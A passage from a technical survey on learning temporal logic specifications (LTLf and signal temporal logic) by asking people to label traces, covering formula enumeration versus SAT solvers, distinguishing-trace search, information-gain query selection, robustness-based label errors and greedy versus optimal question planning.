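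The program also has to check each formula against the labelled traces. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast way to do this. For each formula and trace, the paper's program stores one bit per step, which is 1 if the formula holds at that step. It calculates these bits from those of the formula's parts. The bits for the trace "d c d" are as follows.

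| Formula | Bits | How the program gets them |
|---|---|---|
| c | 010 | Reads them from the trace |
| d | 101 | Reads them from the trace |
| X c | 100 | Shifts the bits of c one place to the left |
| F d | 111 | Writes 1 at every step up to the last 1 in d |
| c ∧ F d | 010 | Combines the bits of c and F d with "and" |
| F(c ∧ F d) | 110 | Writes 1 at every step up to the last 1 in c ∧ F d |

The first bit shows whether the trace satisfies the whole formula. The last row is candidate D of the charging and delivering robot, which accepts "d c d".

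Bathie and colleagues save memory by keeping only one of the formulas that have the same bits on every example. This is safe for their task, finding one formula that fits a fixed set of examples, but a learner that will ask about more traces could discard the target this way. For example, F c and F(c ∧ F d) both have the bits 10 on the trace "c d", so a learner that had seen only this trace would keep just the shorter one, even though the two formulas differ on the trace "c". The learner can safely merge formulas that have the same bits on every trace it might ask about, but this requires much larger tables of bits, and fewer formulas match.

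The number of formulas grows exponentially with their size. Bathie and colleagues found it impractical to list all formulas much beyond size 8, so their program then combines the formulas it has, using only "and" and "or". This helps it find one large formula that fits the examples, but not the complete version space.

A solver can represent the candidates without listing them. Neider and Gavran's *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (2018) turned the search for a smallest formula that fits the examples into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, a set of constraints on true-or-false variables like those LtlTalk uses. Roy and Huang used this idea in one version of their learner. The constraints describe all the formulas that fit the labels, and the solver produces one whenever the learner needs another alternative to its hypothesis.

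The two methods were compared on the targets with unrestricted traces. The size bound is the largest formula size that the learner searches.

| Target size | Size bound | List of formulas | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0.9 s, 0.3 GB | 1.6 s, 0.4 GB |
| 6 | 7 | 1.8 s, 0.4 GB | 3.0 s, 0.4 GB |
| 7 | 8 | 8.8 s, 0.7 GB | 22.4 s, 0.5 GB |
| 7 | 9 | 70 s, 3.4 GB | 2 of 8 runs finished within 600 s, 0.6 GB |
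| 7 | 10 | Not tested | 0 of 8 runs finished within 600 s, 0.7 GB |

The times cover whole runs, including all the questions and about 0.7 seconds to start the program. The list was faster at every size, but its memory use grew quickly. With a size bound of 9, a single run generated 31.4 million formulas, about eight times the average for a bound of 8. Another eightfold increase would produce about 250 million formulas and require roughly 25 GB of memory, more than the 24 GB in the researchers' computer.

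The solver was slow because it found the same formulas repeatedly. Its encoding numbers the parts of a formula and requires every part to have a lower number than the operator that contains it. In G(a → F b), → and G must be numbers 4 and 5, but the other parts can be numbered in three orders: a, b, F; b, a, F; or b, F, a. The solver treats these as three solutions. When the learner finds that a rival is equivalent to its hypothesis, it adds a constraint that excludes only the numbering the solver has just produced. G((a ∧ b) → X c), one of the size-7 targets, has 20 numberings, and a formula of size 9 can have as many as 896.

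Under the exhaustive rule, the learner can stop only after excluding all of these numberings for every formula equivalent to the hypothesis. In all 16 solver runs with bounds of 9 and 10, the hypothesis was already equivalent to the target, and the solver spent the remaining time excluding repeats. Requiring one standard numbering for each formula would remove much of this work, so the measurements may reflect this particular encoding more than solvers in general. However, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods for learning LTL formulas, points out that general-purpose solvers are often a bottleneck because they do not use search techniques designed for this task.

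How the learner stores candidate formulas also limits which rules it can use to choose a trace. With a list, it can count how many candidates accept a trace. A solver that produces one formula at a time does not allow this count, so it suits rules that need only one competing formula or a small committee.

### Finding a trace that distinguishes two formulas

One way to compare two formulas is to turn them into deterministic finite automata (DFAs). A DFA reads a trace one step at a time and, at each step, is in one of a finite number of states. It accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it.

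The learner runs the two automata side by side, so each state of the combined machine is a pair of states. It marks a pair as accepting if exactly one member is accepting. The combined machine then accepts the symmetric difference of the two formulas, the set of traces that satisfy exactly one of them. A search for the shortest path to an accepting pair gives the shortest distinguishing trace. If no such path exists, the formulas are equivalent.

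In the worst case, a DFA is doubly exponential in the size of its formula. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) notes that nondeterministic automata, which can follow several paths at once, avoid one of the two exponentials. But the worst case is a poor guide to typical formulas. The same paper cites a finding by Tabakov, Rozier and Vardi that the smallest DFAs are usually orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic automata that programs build.

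Roy and Huang's default method uses formula progression instead of building the automata in advance. The table-setting robot uses the same technique to rewrite each formula after every action so that it states what must still happen. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) likewise uses progression to construct only the parts of an automaton needed, in that case to compute a strategy for satisfying a formula.

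To compare two formulas, the learner searches pairs of rewritten formulas breadth-first, so it examines all traces of one length before any longer ones. At each pair, it checks whether each formula would hold if the trace ended there. Roy and Huang illustrate the method with a U b and F b. Both require b to happen, but a U b also requires a to hold at every step before that.

| Trace so far | What must still hold | True if the trace ends here? | Possible next steps |
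|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | a U b, F b | no, no | a alone leads to the same pair; b leads to (true, true); neither leads to (false, F b) |
| Neither | false, F b | no, no | Without b, the pair stays the same; with b, it becomes (false, true) |
| Neither, then b | false, true | no, yes | The search stops |

The search skips pairs it has already seen, as well as (true, true), because identical formulas can never give different results later. The shortest distinguishing trace therefore has two steps: neither proposition holds at the first, and b holds at the second. This trace satisfies F b and violates a U b.

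This search is also doubly exponential in the worst case. The program stores each rewritten formula as a set of clauses joined by "or", and each clause is a set of basic parts joined by "and". With m basic parts there are 2^m clauses and up to 2^(2^m) sets of clauses. Roy and Huang's bound allows five basic parts for a U b and four for F b, including two that the program adds to handle the end of a trace. This gives up to 2³² × 2¹⁶ = 2⁴⁸ pairs, or about 280 trillion, but the search needed only three. The program stops a comparison after 100,000 pairs, but this limit did not affect the final result of any run.

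The number of possible steps can also be a problem, because n propositions can hold in 2ⁿ combinations. The two propositions a and b have four combinations, but adding ten more propositions raises that to 4,096. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a program that computes all the results of a step at once, using a decision diagram that tests one proposition at a time. For a U b, the diagram only tests b and then, if b is false, a, so it has three outcomes however many other propositions there are.

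Most comparisons in Roy and Huang's experiments did not need this search. The program first tries a fixed pool of short traces and uses the first one on which the two formulas disagree. The pool contains every trace up to a maximum length, which is set as high as possible without exceeding 5,000 traces. With three propositions, the pool holds all 4,681 traces of up to four steps. When Roy and Huang replaced progression with automata, the learner asked the same questions as it had with progression in all 100 runs. It took at most 13% longer, because it rarely had to build an automaton.

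Short traces are usually enough because small formulas have few parts that can differ. The experiments also limited formulas to two or three nested temporal operators. X X X a has three and depends on the fourth step, the last step the pool covers. A formula with five nested X operators would need six steps. The pool also covers fewer steps when there are more propositions, and with six propositions, 5,000 traces cover only two steps.

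Both the pool and the search include the empty trace, which has no steps. In this framework, G F d and F G d are not quite equivalent, because the empty trace satisfies the first and violates the second. The learner could therefore ask a person to judge the empty trace, which contains no behaviour to judge. Excluding the empty trace prevents this, and the search already excludes it when working within an environment.

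### Scoring the traces

A trace that distinguishes two formulas may split the rest of the version space unevenly. To find the most even split, the learner has to check every candidate on every trace in the pool. Roy and Huang's program generated about 4 million formulas on average for size-7 targets. If all of them were still candidates, a pool of 5,000 traces would require 2 × 10¹⁰ checks.

The table compares the number of checks needed to choose one question, with N candidates, M traces in the pool and a committee of k formulas. The last column uses N = 4 million, M = 5,000 and k = 20.

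| Rule | Checks per question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact expected information gain | N × M | 20 billion |
| Full split | N × M | 20 billion |
| Committee of k | k × M | 100,000 |
| Disagreement between two formulas | At most 2 × M | 10,000 |

For a full split, the learner counts how many of the N candidates accept each of the M traces. Expected information gain requires the same checks, but the learner adds up the probabilities of the accepting candidates instead of counting them, then applies the entropy formula once per trace. Allowing for a different label error rate on each trace adds one more calculation per trace. With a committee, the learner checks each trace against k candidates instead of N. To compare two formulas, the learner makes two checks per trace and stops at the first trace on which they disagree. If they agree on every trace in the pool, the learner also has to run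 the progression search, and if the formulas are equivalent, it has to start again with another rival.

These figures leave out some of the work. After the person answers, a learner with a list has to check all N candidates against the new label. In the example, that takes 4 million checks, 400 times as many as choosing a trace by comparing two formulas. A committee drawn by Markov chain Monte Carlo does not need the list, but generating the samples can take minutes, as it did for the table-setting robot.

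A full split also needs its 20 billion checks only once, because whether a formula accepts a trace doesn't depend on the person's answers. The learner can store the results, which take up 2.5 GB at one bit each. For later questions, it only has to count again among the remaining candidates. If every label halves the version space, all the later counts together take no more work than the first.

The learner can also wait until a few labels have reduced the number of candidates. If each of ten initial labels removed a quarter of the remaining candidates, 4 million formulas would fall to about 225,000, and a full split would need 1.1 billion checks.

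Scoring the whole pool for a full split would probably have added little time to Roy and Huang's learner. Their split order can already take up to N × M checks, because it searches the pool separately for each rival. Even so, the average run with unrestricted traces took 1.83 or 1.84 seconds, whichever order the rivals were tried in.

### Searching all traces instead of a pool

The best trace in a pool may not be the best trace overall. For example, if the eight candidates are "visit cell 1" through "visit cell 8", a trace must visit exactly four of those cells to split the candidates evenly, and a pool of two-step traces contains no trace that long.

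For two formulas, the progression search covers traces of any length because it only has to track one pair at a time. Using it to find the most even split means tracking what every candidate still requires, so each search state contains N rewritten formulas instead of two. If each formula can take s forms, there may be up to s^N combinations.

The table-setting robot uses a state machine of this kind to choose its questions. In their planning study, Shah and colleagues measured the state machine's size for a task with eight objects.

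| Formulas tracked together | States |
|---|---|
| 1 | 193 |
| 3 | 353 |
| 4 | 449 |
| 25 | 3,025 |

Twenty-five unrelated formulas with 193 states each could have about 10⁵⁷ combinations of states. These formulas had only 3,025 because they shared many clauses. For example, when the robot breaks a rule that appears in ten formulas, all ten become false together. Combining the 3,025 states with the 256 possible arrangements of the table gave 774,400 states. That was manageable for a belief containing 25 formulas, but a version space with thousands of more varied formulas could be far too large for this method.

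No known algorithm avoids this growth in general. Deciding whether any trace is accepted by all of k given DFAs is a standard problem in computer science. Wehar (2025), in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*, explains that the usual solution tracks all k automata together, so its running time is exponential in k. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

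Choosing the best trace is at least as hard. Suppose half the learner's belief is on a formula that no trace satisfies, and k other candidates share the remaining half equally. A trace has an acceptance probability of 0.5 only if it satisfies all k candidates. A program that could always find such a trace, or show that none exists, would therefore solve the standard problem.

Tracking all the automata takes about nᵏ steps for k automata with n states each, and there is also evidence that no method can do much better. *The Primal Pathwidth SETH* (2024) cites a result by Oliveira and Wehar that an algorithm with even a slightly smaller exponent would refute the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly any algorithm can solve satisfiability problems. Without relying on a conjecture, Wehar proves a much weaker bound, that the time must grow almost as fast as the square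 of the input's total size.

Limiting the length of the traces makes the problem easier. According to *Finite Automata Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2021), it becomes NP-complete if the running time may grow with the length limit itself, not just with the number of digits in the limit. A program can then check a proposed trace quickly by running it through each automaton, although finding one may still take exponential time. This suggests a compromise for a learner between a pool and an unlimited search. A solver could look for a trace of up to, say, ten steps that satisfies between 40% and 60% of a committee, since an exact half-and-half split would provide hardly any more information.

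### Traces that can occur in an environment

A learner in a known environment should ask only about traces that can occur there. Roy and Huang add the environment to the progression search. Each search state then contains the environment's state and the two rewritten formulas, and the program follows only the steps that the environment allows. The search finds a distinguishing trace if a possible one exists. Sampling possible traces at random can miss one, so failing to find a difference that way does not prove that there is none.

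Their taxi environment has 101 states. Proposition p means that the passenger is in the taxi, and g means that the passenger has reached the destination. The formula F g requires the passenger to arrive, while F(p ∧ F g) requires the passenger to be in the taxi at some point and then to arrive.

If we ignore the environment, a single step in which g holds and p does not is enough to distinguish the two formulas. In the taxi environment, the passenger cannot arrive without first being in the taxi, so both formulas accept the same possible traces. They are equivalent relative to the environment, and the learner can discard one without asking anything.

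The program has to search further before it can reach this conclusion. Once the passenger is in the taxi, F(p ∧ F g) becomes F g ∨ F(p ∧ F g). This means the same as F g, but the program compares how formulas are written, so it treats them as different. It therefore continues until it has examined every reachable combination. There are at most 202 here, because two pairs of formulas can each occur with up to 101 environment states. Runs in the four environments took less than 0.2 seconds on average, including all the comparisons with equivalent rivals.

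An environment can also make distinguishing traces much longer. For some pairs of formulas that Roy and Huang examined, the only possible traces that satisfied the first and violated the second had 14 to 26 steps. Their search stopped after 30 actions and skipped any rival it had not yet resolved. The limit did not change any final result, but a larger environment could require a higher one.

With an environment, the person does not have to judge impossible behaviours, such as a passenger arriving without a ride, but the learner cannot find out which of the two formulas the person had in mind. Under the exhaustive rule, the learner returned the target formula in 85 of 100 runs with unrestricted traces but in only 30 of 80 runs in environments. In the other runs, it returned a different formula that accepted the same possible traces.

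The difference would matter again if an engineer reused F g for a fleet in which another vehicle can collect the passenger. A taxi that never moves would then satisfy F g whenever the other vehicle made the delivery, but F(p ∧ F g) would still require the taxi to carry the passenger. If the specification might be used elsewhere, the learner could report all the formulas it cannot distinguish. It could also describe an impossible trace in words and ask whether that trace would be acceptable, but people may find hypothetical cases harder to judge.

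## Signal temporal logic: thresholds, time bounds and continuous signals

The learners described so far choose from a finite list of formulas. In signal temporal logic (STL), two formulas can have the same structure and differ only in a number, such as a speed limit of 20 or 20.1 m/s, so a single structure gives infinitely many candidates. Bartocci and colleagues describe a parametric version of STL in which a formula is a template, with unknown parameters in place of some thresholds and time bounds. Each choice of parameter values gives one candidate.

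The version space is then a region of parameter values. Every signal has a validity domain, the set of parameter values for which the signal satisfies the template. The learner keeps the part of the version space inside that domain if the person accepts the signal, and the part outside if the person rejects it. Both parts can contain infinitely many candidates, so the learner compares their lengths, areas or volumes instead of counting. A learner with a belief over parameter values compares the probability of each part. The acceptance probability p(w) is the probability that the belief assigns to the validity domain of w, and an error-free label still provides h(p) bits.

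### One threshold

If the template is "the speed is always below v", a signal satisfies the formula when its peak speed is below v. If v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 m/s, the person will accept a signal with a peak of m with probability (40 − m)/40, which is one half when m is 20. If the person answers "yes" to that signal, v is between 20 and 40 and the next peak should be 30. If the answer is "no", v is between 0 and 20 and the next peak should be 10. Each question chosen this way halves the interval, so after n correct answers it is 40/2ⁿ m/s wide. Six answers narrow it to 0.63 m/s and nine to 0.08 m/s, but no finite number of answers gives the exact value, so the designer has to decide how much accuracy is enough.

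The best peak is the median of the belief, which may not be the middle of the interval. If the learner spreads 80% of its belief evenly between 25 and 35 m/s and the rest evenly over the other speeds, it should ask about a trace that peaks at 29.2 m/s.

The entropy of a uniform belief over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's width, so it depends on the unit used to measure the width and can be negative. In this example, it falls from 5.3 bits to −0.7 bits after six answers. But each answer lowers the entropy by 1 bit whatever that unit is, so expected information gain works as before.

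### A threshold and a deadline

With two parameters, many different signals can be equally informative. Consider the template "the speed exceeds c at some time in the first T seconds", with c between 0 and 40 m/s, T between 0 and 10 seconds, and all combinations equally likely. Let M(T) be the highest speed that a signal reaches in its first T seconds. The signal satisfies every candidate with c below M(T), so the candidates it satisfies lie below the curve c = M(T) in the (T, c) plane. This curve never falls as T increases.

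Any signal whose curve has half the area beneath it provides 1 bit. The table shows four of them.

| Signal | Candidates it satisfies | T after "yes" | c after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 20 m/s | c below 20 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20 |
| 0 m/s, then a jump to 40 m/s at 5 s | T at least 5 | 5 to 10 | 0 to 40 |
| 0 m/s, then a jump to 28.3 m/s at 2.9 s | T at least 2.9 and c below 28.3 | 2.9 to 10 | 0 to 28.3 |
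| Steady acceleration from 0 to 40 m/s over 10 s | c below 4T | 0 to 10 | 0 to 40 |

Expected information gain cannot break these ties, and a bad choice can leave one parameter unconstrained. Ten questions about constant speeds determine c to within 0.04 m/s but give no information about T. Ten questions that alternate between constant speeds and jumps to 40 m/s determine c to within 1.25 m/s and T to within 0.31 seconds. Both strategies leave the same area, 0.39 out of the original 400, and so reduce entropy by the same amount.

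One solution is to set a required accuracy for each parameter and ask about whichever is furthest from it. If c must be accurate to 1 m/s and T to half a second, the learner needs six questions about c and five about T. Another solution is to prefer signals that are easy to produce and to judge. A real car cannot jump from 0 to 40 m/s, so a learner that shows only realistic drives has to use sloping curves to learn about the deadline.

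### Which parameter values a label removes

To apply a label, the learner has to know which parameter values make the formula true for the signal. Bartocci and colleagues explain that calculating these values exactly takes time exponential in the size of the formula. The calculation is much easier for a monotonic template, in which raising each parameter either always makes the formula easier to satisfy or always makes it harder. The speed template is monotonic because a later deadline makes the formula easier to satisfy and a higher threshold makes it harder.

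A single check then gives the result for a whole rectangle of candidates. If a signal satisfies the candidate with T = 5 and c = 20, it also satisfies every candidate with a later deadline and a lower threshold. If the person rejects that signal, the learner can remove all of these candidates, which make up a quarter of the original region. If a signal violates the same candidate, it also violates every candidate with an earlier deadline and a higher threshold. The learner can remove those if the person accepts the signal. Further checks at other points locate the rest of the curve.

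*Learning Specifications for Labelled Patterns*, by Basset, Dang and colleagues, uses monotonicity to fit a template that detects heartbeats in electrocardiograms. Raising the template's parameters makes it report more peaks, so it misses fewer real ones but gives more false alarms. The program looks for parameter values that keep both kinds of error within chosen limits. It runs a binary search along the diagonal of a box of parameter values to find where the result changes. That point determines the result throughout the rectangles on either side of it. With two parameters, a boundary point in the center of the box determines the result for half the area. With ten, it would do so for only 0.2% of the volume, so the method needs much more computation as templates gain parameters.

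Basset and colleagues call these tests membership queries, but the tests are about parameter values, and a program answers them by running the detector on labelled recordings. A person would find it hard to say whether "28.3 m/s within 2.9 seconds" is the right requirement. The program also has to map a whole boundary. A learner that asks a person about signals needs far fewer answers because it only has to locate one point, the target.

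Some templates are not monotonic. Suppose a formula requires the indoor temperature to stay above p and the outdoor temperature to stay below the same p. A signal with a constant 21 degrees indoors and 15 degrees outdoors satisfies it for any p between 15 and 21. If the person rejects the signal, two separate intervals of possible values for p remain, and the learner has to track both.

### When the structure is also unknown

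A learner may be unsure about the template as well as the numbers. Its belief is then a mixture. Each template has a probability and its own distribution over its own parameters, and the acceptance probability is

p(w) = Σ P(template) × P(w satisfies the formula | template)

As in query by committee, the learner can estimate p(w) by the share of samples that accept the signal, but here it draws each sample in two steps, first a template and then its parameter values. With 2,000 independent samples, the standard error is about 0.01. The samples have to come from the current belief, so the learner has to draw new ones as the region shrinks. If it kept the original 2,000 and each answer eliminated half of those remaining, about two would be left after ten answers.

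Suppose "always below v" has probability 0.6, "exceeds c in the first T seconds" has probability 0.4, and the parameters have the same uniform distributions as before. The learner considers three constant speeds.

| Constant speed | p | Total gain in bits | About the template | About the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 m/s | 0.575 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 0 m/s | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

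The total gains are almost equal, but the answers provide different information. A car that never moves satisfies every speed limit and fails every requirement to reach a speed, so its label identifies the template. The label for a car driving at 20 m/s is slightly more informative overall but doesn't show whether the person wants a limit or a minimum. Asking about the stationary car first would provide only 0.03 bits less information, and the person could judge it without estimating a speed.

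### Signals that are too close to call

Binary search keeps moving the signal closer to the threshold, where people are most likely to make mistakes. After five answers in the speed limit example, the remaining interval is 1.25 m/s wide, so the next peak will be within 0.63 m/s of the person's limit. Few people could reliably judge that difference by watching a car.

STL measures this closeness with a quantity called robustness. For "the speed is always below v", robustness is v minus the peak speed, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. Its size is a safety margin. Bartocci and colleagues note that if a signal satisfies a formula with robustness k, any other signal that stays within a distance less than k of it at every moment also satisfies the formula.

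A learner can use robustness to predict how likely a label is to be wrong. Suppose the label error rate is 50% when the robustness is zero and halves with each additional m/s of margin in either direction. The rate is then 25% at 1 m/s and about 3% at 4 m/s. Because the error rate depends on which candidate is the target, the learner uses the BALD formula described earlier.

If v can be anywhere from 0 to 40 m/s, a trace that peaks at 20 m/s is still the best question, and it yields 0.87 bits instead of 1. Mistakes are unlikely because most possible limits are far from 20. If the learner already knows that v lies in an interval 1.25 m/s wide, asking about the midpoint yields only 0.03 bits. The learner would then need about 30 answers to gain one bit, so there is little point in continuing.

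If other candidates are still possible, the learner can do better by asking about a trace farther from the threshold it is trying to locate. Suppose the remaining candidates for a speed limit are 20 m/s, with probability 0.50, and 22 and 30 m/s, with probability 0.25 each.

| Peak | Limits that would allow it | Gain without errors | Gain with margin-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 m/s | 22 and 30 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
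| 26 m/s | 30 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

Without errors, a peak of 21 m/s is best because it divides the belief in half. But it is only 1 m/s from two of the three limits, which together have 75% of the belief. A peak of 26 m/s is at least 4 m/s from all three limits and is close to the best choice under this error model. Uncertainty sampling would still ask about a peak near 21 m/s.

Once the limit of 30 m/s is ruled out, that option is no longer available. If the limits of 20 and 22 m/s were then equally likely, the best signal would provide only 0.19 bits of information. The designer could accept either limit, perhaps choosing the stricter one for safety, or ask the person for a number.

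Robustness only partly predicts how hard a trace is for a person to judge. A car that exceeds the limit by 5 m/s for a tenth of a second has the same robustness as one that exceeds it by 5 m/s for a minute, but the second is much easier to notice. Robustness can also make a slightly missed deadline look like an obvious violation. If a car has to exceed 20 m/s within 5 seconds and jumps from 0 to 40 m/s after 5.1 seconds, its robustness is −20, but a person would have to notice a delay of a tenth of a second to see the violation. An error model for deadlines therefore needs a margin in time as well as in speed, and its parameters should come from tests of how well people judge such signals.

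### Systems that learn STL by asking questions

Several systems learn STL formulas by asking questions, but their published descriptions do not mention using information gain or disagreement among candidate formulas to choose which signals a person should label. Some of these systems query a machine instead of a person.

*Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Sabato and Kong, 2016) describes a program that looks for a requirement that an existing system always meets, but only narrowly. One of its templates is "the speed exceeds π at some time before τ", which has the same structure as the example with c and T. The program first finds parameter values that fit the signals collected so far, which is quick because monotonicity allows a binary search. It then looks for a starting condition under which the system violates the resulting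 formula. If it finds one, it adds the signal from that run to the collection and repeats both steps.

In the second task, the program chooses its questions. Each question is a starting condition, for which a simulator returns a robustness value rather than a yes or no. Because simulations are slow, the program uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for untried conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program selects conditions by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted result. The bonus is larger where the prediction is already promising, so the program spends less time exploring conditions that are merely unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues report that, on a mathematical test function and a model of an automatic transmission, this method did 30% to 40% better on average than alternatives such as Nelder–Mead, a standard optimization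 method.

This rule looks for the worst case of one formula at a time, without using information gain or disagreement. That suits a search for violations. The program also learns what a system does, which may not be what anyone wants. If every simulated car takes 9 seconds to reach 20 m/s, the program could learn a deadline just over 9 seconds even though the driver wanted 5.

Linard and Tůmová's *Active Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) is closer to the learners in the earlier sections, because its learner asks for yes-or-no labels on signals. The learner builds a decision tree, a series of tests that sort signals into acceptable and unacceptable, and updates it as labels arrive. According to Roy and Huang, it also asks equivalence queries, which the teacher answers by measuring the distance between the learned formula and the target. Linard and Tůmová tested the method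 on robot navigation tasks, and these experiments, rather than a proof, are their evidence that it converges to the target.

The teacher in that work was the system under test. A person could label the signals but could hardly calculate a distance to a formula that exists only in their head. KTH's *STL Satisfaction Visualization for Temporal Logic Inference*, a master's thesis proposal that Linard co-supervised, describes a program that would draw acceptable and unacceptable driving signals for an expert to label. It would also display the whole region that the learned formula allows, so that the expert could check it and draw new examples. The signals are meant to be varied and representative, which is a different goal from choosing the ones that best separate the remaining candidates.

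*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) presents DialogueSTL, a system that asks a user questions. It starts with a description such as "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube" and a few demonstrations, often only one. It matches phrases in the description to propositions and operators and combines them into templates. In this example it generates nine templates, then asks whether the two tasks have to happen in sequence, and the answer eliminates six. If the description does not give a time limit or say which cube to pick up, the system asks the user. It then chooses a formula that agrees with the demonstrations.

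DialogueSTL also inserts delays into a demonstration and asks the user whether the slower version is acceptable. This is a membership query about a time bound, but the system does not choose the delay by information gain or disagreement. It does not need to when the user can state the number. If the limit is equally likely to be any whole number of seconds from 1 to 16, a user who states it correctly provides 4 bits, as much as four perfectly chosen labels. Asking for the number works better for a deadline the user already has in mind than for a comfortable braking force, which most passengers would recognize but could not express as a number. Mohammadinejad and colleagues tested the system with an oracle user, so their results do not show how well people answer either kind of question.

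### Preferences among acceptable signals

A person may find two car rides acceptable but prefer one of them. *Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2021) represents such preferences by attaching weights to the operators in an STL formula. The weights change a signal's robustness but never whether it satisfies the formula. If a formula requires a car to stay below a speed limit and keep a minimum distance from pedestrians, its robustness is the smaller of the two margins after each is multiplied by its weight.

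| Ride | Speed margin (m/s) | Distance margin (m) | Robustness with weights 1 and 1 | Robustness with weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with more space | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Slow, with less space | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Equal weights rank the slow ride higher, and weights of 3 and 1 rank the fast one higher. Both rides satisfy the formula whatever the weights, so membership queries cannot reveal them. To learn the weights, the learner has to ask which of two rides the person prefers. Whatever the person answers, no choice of weights can rank a ride that violates the formula above one that satisfies it, which is an advantage for safety. However, weights cannot represent every preference. If one ride has larger margins for both speed and distance, no positive weights can rank the other ride higher. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (2026) studies which rankings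 weighted formulas can express.

Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, find the weights that agree with as many of a given set of comparisons as possible. Earlier methods used random sampling or gradient descent, which can miss the best solution. The problem is difficult because the unknown weights multiply one another in nested formulas. Karagulle and colleagues remove the parts of each formula that cannot affect a signal's robustness, then take logarithms to turn the products into sums, so that a standard solver can find the optimum. They tested the method on robot navigation and Formula 1 race data. The comparisons are fixed in advance, so the method does not use information gain or disagreement to choose them. However, a learner could use such a solver to find two sets of weights that fit all the answers so far,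 then ask about a pair of rides that the two sets rank differently.

Researchers have also used a Bayesian belief over the weights to choose which comparisons to ask about. In tests with simulated preferences, this method converged faster than choosing comparisons at random. When people compared rides in a driving simulator, the learned formulas agreed with 94% of the answers used for training and 79% of later ones. Some of that gap may come from people answering inconsistently, and some from preferences that no choice of weights can represent.

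## What is lost by looking only one question ahead

Expected information gain, uncertainty sampling, generalized binary search and query by committee all score a trace by its next label alone, without considering later questions. Researchers call such rules myopic or greedy. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) explains that they can miss a better plan because they always choose the largest immediate gain, even though a smaller gain from an early measurement sometimes makes larger gains possible later.

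In the example of the robot that charges and delivers, suppose the learner thinks the person probably either cares only about delivery or insists on a strict order.

| Candidate | Meaning | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | The robot delivers at some point | 0.40 |
| B | The robot charges at some point | 0.05 |
| C | The robot does both, in any order | 0.05 |
| D | The robot charges at some point and delivers then or later | 0.10 |
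| E | The robot makes no delivery before its first charge, and it does deliver | 0.40 |

The entropy of this belief is 1.82 bits. The trace "d c" satisfies A, B and C, so its acceptance probability is 0.50 and asking about it yields 1 bit of information. A greedy learner therefore asks about it first. The trace "d" satisfies only A and yields 0.97 bits. The two trees show how each plan continues and how many questions it needs for each target.

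```
Starting with "d c": 2.1 questions on average

"d c"?
├─ yes: "d"?
│       ├─ yes: A (2)
│       └─ no:  "c"?
│               ├─ yes: B (3)
│               └─ no:  C (3)
└─ no:  "d c d"?
        ├─ yes: D (2)
        └─ no:  E (2)

Starting with "d": 1.9 questions on average

"d"?
├─ yes: A (1)
└─ no:  "d c d"?
        ├─ no:  E (2)
        └─ yes: "d c"?
                ├─ no:  D (3)
                └─ yes: "c"?
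                        ├─ yes: B (4)
                        └─ no:  C (4)
```

After "d c", one of the two likely targets remains, along with one or two unlikely ones. The learner can predict the next label with 80% confidence, so that label provides only 0.72 bits. Starting with "d" provides 0.03 fewer bits at first, but a "yes" identifies A. After a "no", the next question provides 0.92 bits, and any further questions provide a full bit each.

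No plan can average fewer than 1.9 questions. Huffman coding, a method from data compression, gives the lowest average that yes-or-no questions could achieve if a trace existed for every way of dividing the candidates. It repeatedly merges the two least likely groups, and the average is the sum of the merged probabilities, here 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.00 = 1.90.

Like the earlier plan that started with "d c d", the better plan can take four questions instead of three, and it can do worse if the belief is wrong. Greedy selection sometimes finds the best plan, as it did with the belief used earlier, in which E had probability 0.50 and D 0.30.

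### Why exact planning is out of reach

A program can find the best plan by working backwards from the smallest sets of candidates. For each set, it chooses the trace that gives the lowest average number of questions, which is one plus the weighted average for the two parts that the question splits the set into. Twenty candidates have about a million subsets, which a computer can handle, but 1,000 candidates have about 10³⁰¹.

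Computer scientists call this the optimal decision tree problem. In *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025) cite a 1976 proof by Hyafil and Rivest that it is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also yield fast methods for many other problems that have no known ones. They also cite a proof that, if the candidates may have unequal probabilities, it is NP-hard even to guarantee an average number of questions within a factor smaller than ln N of the lowest possible, where N is the number of candidates.

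Temporal logic does not make the general problem easier. For any finite list of traces, there is an LTLf formula that exactly those traces satisfy, so the table of candidates and labels can have any pattern. The problem may be easier when the candidates come from a narrow template.

### How far a greedy learner can fall behind

In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, Dasgupta proved that a greedy rule is approximately as good as any other strategy for minimizing the number of labels. Zhuo and Nagarajan state the bound as 4 ln(1/p_min) times the best strategy's number of questions, where p_min is the probability of the least likely candidate. In the example above, p_min is 0.05, so the bound is 12 times, but the greedy plan takes only 1.1 times as many questions as the best one. They also report that, for N equally likely candidates, choosing the most even split takes at most ln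 N times the best average number of questions, which is 6.9 times for 1,000 candidates.
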